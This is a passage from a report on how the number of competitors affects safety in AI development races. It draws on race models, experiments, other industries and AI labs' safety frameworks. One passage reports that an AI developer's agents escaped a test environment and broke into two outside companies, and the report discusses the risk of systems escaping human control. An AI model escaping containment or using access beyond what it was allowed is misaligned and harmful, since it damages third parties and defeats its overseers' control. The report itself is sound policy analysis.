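In most of the models so far, competitors are equals, but a new developer could start level with the leaders, a few weeks behind them or years behind. Its position affects the risks it takes and the risks the leaders take in response. A laggard may give up, as in the Harris and Vickers races, and the leader can then be careful. Or it may take risks to catch up, which makes the race more dangerous.

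### Why laggards gamble

In a tournament, only the ranking matters, so a competitor that is behind gains from making its result less predictable. Suppose a developer expects to finish one point behind its rival, and the final gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. The developer wins about 2% of the time. If it bets on an untested method that raises the standard deviation to two points, it wins 31% of the time, even though its average result is no better. The leader has the opposite interest, since a similar bet would lower its own chance of winning from 98% to 69%.

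When there are more than two competitors, even equally matched ones have a reason to take risks. Suppose their results all follow the same bell curve, and one of them triples the spread of its results. It still wins half the time against one rival, but its chance of winning rises from 33% to 43% against two rivals and from 25% to 39% against three. Beating several rivals takes an exceptional result, which a wider spread makes more likely, and finishing last is no worse than finishing second.

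A larger field may therefore encourage risk-taking, but "risk" here means an uncertain result rather than a chance of disaster. A developer that tries an unproven training method may risk only its own budget. The argument is relevant to safety only when the risk-taking involves skipping precautions.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han reviewed earlier tournament experiments. Participants often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. The effect also varied with the rules and whether participants had won or lost before.

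### When a laggard gives up

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and has a chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, or it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at the second level can also deploy a weaker version, which it understands better and which is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, the technology is safe and certain to work.

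Winning is worth 0, losing costs *e* (the enmity between the states, from 0 to 1) and a disaster costs both states 1. In the simplest case, a laggard that waits is certain to lose. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *d*. Winning saves it *e*, while a disaster costs it 1 − *e* more than losing would. It therefore gambles if *we* is greater than *d*(1 − *e*), which is the same as

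*e*(*w* + *d*) > *d*.

Suppose deployment gives the laggard an 11% chance of disaster and a 39% chance of winning. The laggard then gambles on deployment, rather than waiting, whenever enmity is above 0.22. If weaker technology cuts its chance of winning to 4%, enmity has to be above 0.73. In the full model, too, the laggard gambles only if it is hostile enough and its technology is good enough.

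The risk of disaster may rise or fall when a laggard catches up. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, a laggard's best version of the technology has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, but a state that has caught up can deploy an equally capable version with a 1% chance. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, a tie is safer than a gap. When enmity is low or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard holds back until it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous.

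In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a closer race is always more dangerous when capabilities are public. In that model, a team that becomes more capable does not also learn how to make the technology safer. The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer that catches up also learns to control what it builds. If it does, the most dangerous entrant may be a hostile one that is somewhat behind rather than level.

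Safety research can also bring a laggard back into the race. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard waits if its best version has a disaster risk slightly above 17% and deploys if the risk is slightly below. An improvement that lowers the risk past this threshold makes each deployment safer but raises the overall chance of disaster.

Stafford and colleagues extended the model to three states. One leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is low or the laggards' technology is poor, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the laggards' technology is good. Between these extremes, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. These results compare positions among three states, so they do not show what happens when a third state joins two others.

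The authors suspect that extra competitors add risk, because each has less chance of winning with a safe technology if it waits. A short calculation supports this when states are tied. Two tied states will both wait for the safe version if *e*(*w* + *d*) is no more than 2*d*, where *w* and *d* now describe the version they could deploy early. The limit falls to 1.5*d* with three tied states and 1.33*d* with four, so waiting becomes somewhat harder to sustain. Polborn's model gives the opposite result because a small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals than one, whereas in this model a single successful deployment beats all rivals at once.

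### When a laggard cannot see the gap

Being far behind can lead a laggard to give up only if it knows it is far behind. A weak state that knows its own capability but not its rival's takes risks even if the rival has an unbeatable lead.

Letting states see each other's capabilities does not always make a race safer. In a high-enmity example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is safer than private information if a lead of 0.1 in the final score wins less than about 65% of the time. If such a lead wins more often, private information is safer, because two states that can see they are close have a stronger reason to cut corners. Published test scores could similarly discourage an AI developer a year behind and spur on one a few weeks behind.

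Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with historical races. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile program, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles faster. In 1961, it learned that it was ahead, with 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. In the space race, the gap was small and public, and the first American satellite followed Sputnik by four months. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they were openly far behind the nuclear powers and stayed out of the race.

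These cases show that the theory is plausible but do not test it. They were chosen as illustrations, and the evidence is mostly about how fast states built things, not which precautions they skipped. The missile case is also ambiguous, since a state that was sure it was far behind should have given up.

The published model has only two competing states. An earlier draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines the gap as the leader's capability minus the second-highest, so a third competitor would not matter when capabilities are public. But the draft also solves the model for only two competitors. An example with three competitors shows when the third matters.

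### A leader, a close second and a distant third

In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, there is a limit to how safe the leader can be without being overtaken by a rival. This limit is the gap between the leader and that rival, divided by the rival's enmity. With several rivals, the lowest of these limits determines how safe the leader chooses to be.

If the second developer is 0.2 points behind and has an enmity of 0.4, its limit is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. In a two-way race, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. The table shows what happens when a third developer joins.

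| Third developer | Gap to leader | Enmity | Its limit | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, as hostile as the second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Distant, very hostile | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| More distant, very hostile | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Just behind the leader | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Level with the leader | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

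A third developer 0.4 points behind changes the leader's choice only if its enmity is above 0.8, twice the second developer's. If it is more than 0.5 points behind, it has no effect however hostile it is. A newcomer level with the leader removes all safety even if it is no more hostile than the others.

Distant rivals matter more when luck plays a part. Suppose a lead of 0.2 in the final score wins 73% of the time against a single rival, and every developer has an enmity of 1. With only two developers in the race, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.48 and the risk of disaster is 58%. Adding a third developer 0.4 points behind lowers the leader's safety to 0.41 and raises the risk to 66%. Adding one 1 point behind instead lowers the leader's safety only to 0.47. If the highest score always won, the leader would choose 0.2 with or without either third developer. Luck therefore makes the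 race safer overall, even though it makes the leader react to more distant rivals.

### People in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested some of these ideas in an online experiment where pairs of participants played companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also gave higher immediate earnings. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

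The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 units, worth £2, or the players split the prize if they were tied. A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser faced no such risk, and one player's setback never harmed the other.

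Participants responded surprisingly little to the maximum risk. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, the average rate of Unsafe choices after the first round was 64% when the maximum was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each when the maximum was 10%, but only 7 when it was 90%. Two who always chose Safe would get 59 each. The researchers had predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups but found none. Participants' choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played in the race.

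Being behind had a modest and uncertain effect. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. At one step behind, someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it 57% of the time. A full step is a large gap, because choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival gains only half a step.

That estimate was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate had the opposite sign, meaning that those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data show. The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. If a participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the participant's odds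 of choosing Unsafe in the next round by more than 80%.

The researchers had not planned these two analyses in advance, and they did not randomly assign positions or rivals' moves, so the results may not be causal. If people copy a rival's Unsafe choice, a third player might give them another Unsafe choice to copy, but every race had only two players, so the experiment could not test this.

### Language models in larger races

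In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and added races with three, four and five companies. In the two-player version, seven models chose Unsafe in 17% to 83% of the first five rounds, compared with 56% for people. Two small OpenAI models played the larger races, each against copies of itself. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe and what each company earned per round if all companies made the same choice.

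| Companies | Earnings if all choose Safe | Earnings if all choose Unsafe | GPT-5-nano: Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models chose Unsafe most often in races with four companies, but there were only ten races for each combination of model, number of companies and maximum risk. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more or less often as companies were added.

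Other conditions also changed with the number of companies. The companies shared a fixed benefit of 4 units in each round, while choosing Safe always cost each company 1 unit. With five companies, they therefore all lost money in any round where everyone chose Safe. A tie for first place also split the prize among more winners, and the prompts grew longer. The rules for moving forward, ending the race and suffering a setback stayed the same. Pham and colleagues did not run a matching set of two-company races, so their results cannot show the effect of going from two companies to three.

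Being ahead or behind had no consistent effect on risk-taking. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%). The researchers suspect this is because Unsafe choices move a company into the lead. When the prompt did not describe the executive, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84% to 87% of the time in every position.

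Such models also may not understand the game. The researchers tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that did not play in the larger races. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a move changed the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings.

Even a model that understood the game would poorly represent a company or a government, because it has no investors, staff or citizens and loses nothing in a disaster. Its choices also depend heavily on the prompt. In the two models the researchers tested this way, changing the executive described in the prompt from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Changing the number of companies from three to five never moved either model's average by more than 11 points.

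## What other competitive fields show about quality and safety

Nobody has measured how an extra rival changes an AI developer's precautions against catastrophe. In other fields, researchers can count mistakes and compare competitors under different amounts of pressure. Scientists do hastier work on projects that are likely to attract rivals, and garages are more likely to pass polluting cars on emissions tests when other garages are nearby. But when American nuclear plants began to sell power in competitive markets, their safety records did not get worse and may have improved.

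### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models a scientist who decides how long to refine a result before publishing it. More time improves the work but raises the chance that another team publishes first. Important proteins attract more scientists, so the model predicts that the most important work is the most rushed.

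Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit their results. They kept only the first structure released for each protein, and measured four things:

- A project's potential is its predicted citation rank, based on facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it.
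- Competition is a yes-or-no measure of whether a second team had already deposited the same protein, or a similar one, when the first team's structure became public. It does not count rivals.
- Speed is the time between collecting X-ray data and depositing the finished structure. It leaves out the months that scientists may spend growing protein crystals.
- Quality combines three technical scores, which cover the sharpness of the data, the fit between the proposed shape and data that the scientists set aside, and the share of physically implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so scientists cannot inflate them.

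Structures at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10% chance of being in a race, compared with 6% for those at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

The gap in quality might arise because important proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for protein size reduced the gap by only about a tenth, and among projects led by the same scientist it was still about 0.5 standard deviations. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to worry about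 being first. For proteins of low potential, the two kinds of team did work of similar quality. As potential rose, quality fell faster in the ordinary laboratories, by an extra 0.4 standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential. That figure is probably the better estimate of competition's effect, because a protein's difficulty should affect both kinds of team.

The most direct test is less convincing, because structures that were actually in a race scored only 0.02 standard deviations below the others, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein argue that their race variable is a poor measure of the competition scientists feared, since a scientist may hurry because of a rival who never appears. This is plausible, but it means their main result relies on a protein's importance as a proxy for competition.

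A survey experiment supports their reading. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied the chance that another team was working on it. Those told a rival was unlikely expected to take 17 months, and those told one was very likely expected to take 11. An index of the checks they planned to do before submitting fell by only 3.4%, far less than the expected time did. Answers from other sciences were broadly similar, but only about 8% of the researchers contacted in that larger survey completed it, and all of them were describing imaginary projects.

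Competition can make people rush even when the winner doesn't take the whole prize, as it does in science, where coming second still brings much of the reward. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals.

The study is hard to apply to AI mainly because it compares a low chance of having a rival with a higher one. The leading developers already know they have rivals, so a fourth would add little to that chance. Hill and Stein also expect their result only where extra time reliably improves the work. That may be true of testing a finished model, but it is less clear for safety problems that need a new idea.

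Later teams of scientists recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, mostly by repeating the experiments. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), an interview study, links competition to premature publication but also to more reliable results, because competing groups check each other's findings. Repeating work and checking rivals' findings would not help after a permanent loss of control over AI.

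### When customers want less care

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests, which 11,423 facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage that loses a customer also loses years of repair work.

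Each additional garage within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, and for the area. Because only about 7% of cars fail, this difference amounts to more than one in a hundred failures. The increase associated with the first nearby rival was about three times this average, and pass rates kept rising until about the sixth. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

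Garages do not choose their locations at random, so Bennett and colleagues do not treat the result as definitely causal. But several comparisons suggest that leniency explains it. Facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby. Competition raised pass rates for cars from model year 2000 or earlier, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but not for newer ones. It also had no clear effect for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

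The study also finds that new entrants respond more to competition than established garages do, but its estimates suggest that most entrants are not more lenient. An entrant's pass rate rises by about 0.29 percentage points with each nearby rival, compared with 0.07 for an established garage. However, entrants with no nearby rivals pass almost a full percentage point fewer cars than established garages do. An entrant is therefore more lenient than an established garage only when it has at least five nearby rivals, and the average garage has fewer than two. Bennett and colleagues' conclusion that entrants lead the race to the bottom is too strong.

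In this market, customers want less care than the law requires, and the harm falls on people who breathe the exhaust. AI developers' customers do value reliable models, but they have little reason to pay for precautions against a catastrophe. A customer who chooses a slightly more capable but riskier model gets the whole benefit of the extra capability and bears almost none of the added danger. The study may apply more directly to companies that audit AI developers, if developers can choose their own auditors.

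Credit-rating agencies have the same problem, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings, while investors lose money if the ratings are too generous. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. This is one of the few results from a market with as few competitors as frontier AI. Bennett and colleagues also describe a 2010 study by Snyder, in which liver-transplant centers exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. Because competing centers did the same, patients ended up in about the same place on the list as if every center had been honest.

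Among carmakers, too, fiercer competition was associated with more cheating. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared emissions on the road with two measures of competition: a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead.

However, less rivalry does not guarantee more care. Three German carmakers coordinated to limit the size of the tanks holding the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left buyers more trunk space but increased pollution. An agreement among AI developers could likewise weaken precautions if nobody outside the group checked its terms.

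More firms also do not always lead to more misconduct. In a theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2022), a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to entry by moving into niches, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. If the same is true of AI, a newcomer that leads developers to specialize would be less worrying than one that competes for the same prize.

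### What a bank has to lose

Economists have debated for decades whether competition makes banks riskier. Much of the debate concerns franchise value, which is what a bank's owners expect to earn from staying in business. In 1990, Michael Keeley argued that competition had made American banks riskier by reducing this value. Insured savers have little reason to leave a bank that gambles. Its owners keep the profit if the gamble succeeds. If it fails, the insurer repays the savers and the owners lose the franchise, so they have less to lose when the franchise is worth less. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid less to borrow from large, uninsured depositors, who presumably considered them safer.

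In a hypothetical example, a bank can take a gamble that, for every 100 it has lent, earns an extra 2 with a probability of 90% and otherwise destroys the bank. On average, the owners gain 1.8 and lose a tenth of the franchise value, so they gamble if the franchise is worth less than 18. If competition reduces its value from 20 to 15, they take the same gamble they would previously have declined.

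Boyd and De Nicolò reached the opposite conclusion in 2005 by considering how borrowers respond to interest rates. A bank with few rivals can charge high interest rates. Borrowers who owe more interest keep less of the profit from a safe project, so they take bigger risks and default more often. Competition lowers interest rates, so it can make a bank's loans safer.

In 2010, Martinez-Miera and Repullo pointed out that lower interest rates also reduce what a bank earns from borrowers who repay, which it needs to cover its losses on those who default. For example, if 5% of borrowers default and repay nothing, a bank that earns a 6% margin on its other loans can cover the loss, but a bank that earns 3% cannot. In their model, the risk of bank failure generally falls as the first few rivals enter a concentrated market, because borrowers are less likely to default at lower rates, and then rises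 as profit margins become too thin.

The benefit from safer borrowers has no obvious counterpart in frontier AI, so the banking theories do not suggest that adding a fourth developer would reduce risk. The counterpart of franchise value is the existing business that a developer would lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's model, this business is worth the same however many developers compete. Judging from banking, that is too optimistic, because a new developer can also take customers and push down prices.

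That difference can reverse one of Gan's results. When each developer adds its own danger, Gan finds that a fourth developer slightly lowers the others' hurdle, from 8.3% to 8.0% a month. But if the newcomer also reduces the value of each existing business by a quarter, the same formula gives a hurdle of 9.2%, and the others speed up. A reduction of just over 6% would cancel the benefit. A new developer that competes for the leaders' current customers could therefore make them more reckless even if it hardly affects their chances of winning the larger prize.

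### Why safety could pay at nuclear plants

Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold.

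In a summary of the research for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reported fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that indicate a malfunction. Workers' radiation exposure also fell. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The plants were also producing more electricity at the time, which one might have expected to cause more problems.

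Hausman's explanation is that unsafe events had become expensive for the owners. A nuclear plant costs a lot to build but little to run, so it earns a large profit on each unit of electricity and loses that profit whenever it shuts down. A 1,000-megawatt plant that earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs loses $480,000 for every day it is closed. Maintenance that prevented accidents therefore also protected profits. The incentive to avoid outages was probably weaker under the old rules, because regulators set prices to cover a utility's costs.

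This result depended on a regulator that could close an unsafe plant. Hausman warns that it might not hold under weaker safety rules, or at a plant that is about to close and has few future profits to protect. The second case applies Keeley's argument about banks to nuclear plants.

The improvement itself is also in doubt. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned reactor shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The safest conclusion is only that market pressure did not visibly harm safety at these plants.

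After the sales, the plants faced more pressure from the market, but ownership also became more concentrated, so the number of rivals did not simply increase. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that most nuclear companies had owned only one or two reactors before deregulation, but afterward the three largest controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. The plants were also not in a race. A plant might have saved money by skipping maintenance, but it would have gained no special advantage by producing electricity a month before its competitors.

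Evidence from other industries suggests that the speed of a change can matter as much as competition itself. A review of American airlines, American railroads and British nuclear power found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation, according to edie's *new report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. The long-term safety records of the airlines and railroads improved, although better technology may explain part of that. But the review also found that rapid change could cause safety problems during the transition, as staff cuts, new management and financial pressure affected how people worked.

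### Which features predict the direction

The table compares the fields with the clearest evidence. "Care" means quality of work in the first row, strictness of assessment in the next two, and avoidance of danger in the last two.

| Field | What changed | Who bears most of the harm | What less care can gain | Effect of competition on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | A rival became more likely | Later users of the work | Credit for being first | Less care |
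| Emissions tests | More garages nearby | People who breathe the exhaust | Repeat customers | Less care |
| Credit ratings | A third agency entered | Investors | Fees from bond issuers | Less care |
| Banking | Profit margins fell | Deposit insurers and the public | Higher returns | Disputed |
| Nuclear power | Plants sold at market prices | Owners in an outage, the public in a disaster | Lower maintenance costs | No clear loss, perhaps more care |

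Five fields are too few to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together, but they rule out some simple explanations. Making quality visible is not enough to protect it. Anyone can look up the technical scores of a protein structure, but scientists still rushed because the reward for being first outweighed the penalty for a poor score. At nuclear plants, a visible fault could stop production, so the owner paid for it directly. Published safety tests are likely to make AI developers more careful only if a bad result makes them lose customers, money or permission to release a model.

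Companies do not always take less care when outsiders would bear most of the harm either, as they would in a nuclear disaster. A company's incentive to take care depends on how much of the harm it would bear itself. Liability can make it pay for some of the damage, but it cannot pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could cover at most 10%. If new competitors had already reduced its value to $750 billion, it could cover only 7.5%. New competitors can therefore weaken liability even if the law stays the same, for the same reason that they can make a bank more willing to gamble.

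When there is a prize for being first, any precaution that takes time makes winning it less likely. Scientists faced this problem, but nuclear operators could stop for repairs without losing their place to a rival. Frontier AI is more like science in this respect, and its prize could be much larger.

These features suggest that an extra rival affects different AI failures differently. If a model deletes a customer's files or leaks its data, the customer notices and can switch to another developer. An extra rival makes switching easier, so it probably encourages developers to prevent such failures. But customers cannot observe a small chance that a future system will escape human control, outsiders would bear most of the harm, and preventing an escape may take months that a developer believes it cannot spare. In this case, an extra rival is more likely to reduce care, unless a regulator or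 a common rule penalizes developers for taking the risk before a disaster happens.

More competition could therefore improve the safety record that customers see while increasing the risk of a catastrophe. Hausman has to assume that nuclear plants with fewer minor incidents are also less likely to have a major accident, because nobody can measure the risk of a disaster directly. That is reasonable when the same maintenance prevents both. It would be a poor assumption for AI if developers responded to a new rival by moving staff from research on loss of control to fixing faults that customers complain about.

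## How AI developers have responded to their rivals

AI developers disclose little about how much staff time or computing power they devote to safety. They do publish safety frameworks, the rules a company uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both include provisions about rivals, which give some direct evidence of how leading developers plan to respond to a careless competitor.

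### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, such as helping people create biological weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI announced an exception in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If another frontier developer releases such a model "without instituting comparable safeguards", OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must stay "more protective" than the rival's.

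Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception at the time, but OpenAI still uses the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company applied it to its upcoming Astra model and concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the level above "High".

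Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it does not invoke the exception. The internal group that judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient has to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and the safeguards on them. The exception's conditions do not apply to this step.

Anthropic takes a different approach, promising to delay a model only in certain competitive situations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

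- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a similar case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In other situations, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. If several developers are close together and one is careless, neither promise applies. Many of the race models predict the strongest pressure to cut corners in that situation. With three developers as close as they were in November 2026, Anthropic would also struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was about to catch up.

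### Why the least careful rival matters more in a larger field

OpenAI's exception makes sense if total risk depends only on the least careful developer, as in Polborn's model, because matching a careless rival then adds no risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, explains why total risk may still rise. Accidents such as harmful medical advice become more common as more people use a model, so a second careless developer adds harm. A company can also misjudge a rival's capabilities or safeguards and mistakenly weaken its own safeguards.

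Adding developers makes it more likely that at least one is careless. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, whatever the others do. Separately, suppose the strength of each rival's safeguards is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rivals | Chance that at least one is careless | Average safeguards of the least careful |
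|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50 |
| 2 | 19% | 33 |
| 3 | 27% | 25 |
| 4 | 34% | 20 |

A fourth frontier developer gives each of the other three a third rival. In this example, the chance that OpenAI has grounds to lower its safeguards rises from 19% to 27%, and the level it must stay above falls from 33 to 25. Anthropic's second promise applies only if every competitor is careful, so the chance that it applies falls from 81% to 73%.

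A careless rival's release could change the safeguards that OpenAI requires of itself, even if the rival is far behind, as long as OpenAI counts it as a frontier developer. OpenAI's thresholds are fixed levels of capability, so a developer that trails by months may still cross them. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can try to remove the model's safeguards. In most race models, by contrast, a distant entrant barely affects the leaders.

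GovAI describes two ways standards could erode. One careless developer could lead several others to lower their safeguards at the same time. Or companies could make a series of changes that each seem too small to matter, which GovAI calls a "boiling frog" effect. If four developers each added half a percentage point of risk every year, the total risk would rise by about 10 percentage points in five years.

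With more developers, it is also more likely that one will invent a better precaution that others can copy. Anthropic promises to make a "significant effort" to match a rival's precaution if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, but does not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

### What competition explains

The best-documented change in a safety commitment is Anthropic's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if those measures were not ready, regardless of what rivals did. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that makes its promises to delay depend on what competitors do. Firstpost reported that the company gave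 "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons.

The new text and the stated reasons for it are public, but the influence of any particular rival can only be inferred. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it says this situation "has not yet arisen". So it was responding to what it expected rivals to do.

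Anthropic might have wanted looser rules even without new competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the old commitment had not produced agreement about how dangerous various models were, and that Anthropic had sometimes changed the requirements when they were inconvenient.

Testing time is a more direct measure of care. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Competition is a plausible explanation, since several rivals released strong models over the next two years. Automation is another, since the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 puts every covered model through automated tests and adds slower expert reviews only where the company considers them necessary. The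 shorter reviews may therefore be less thorough or just more efficient.

An entrant can also raise standards. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already well established. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI and DeepMind then developed their own frameworks, and California and New York later passed laws requiring such frameworks. Mowshowitz lists this among the policy's successes. The two companies may have had other reasons to act, such as pressure from governments, but the sequence is evidence against the idea that later entrants are always less careful.

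OpenAI has also paused model training after an accident, though no rival had agreed to do the same. In July 2026, it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

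OpenAI may have been less careful before the accident. In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the attacks (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Fear of falling behind could explain this, but so could cost or an honest disagreement about the warnings.

### Calls to slow down together

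A short pause lowers a developer's chance of winning much less than a long one does. In Gan's main example, a developer with two equal rivals has a 33% chance of winning, which drops to 32% if it falls a month behind and 17% if it falls a year behind. OpenAI's pause is therefore compatible with the belief that no developer can slow down alone for long.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The signatories know their companies well, so their account of the pressure deserves some weight. But the belief that rivals will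 race regardless can be self-fulfilling, because it gives a developer less reason to hold back.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make them safer. The plan has three steps:

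1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
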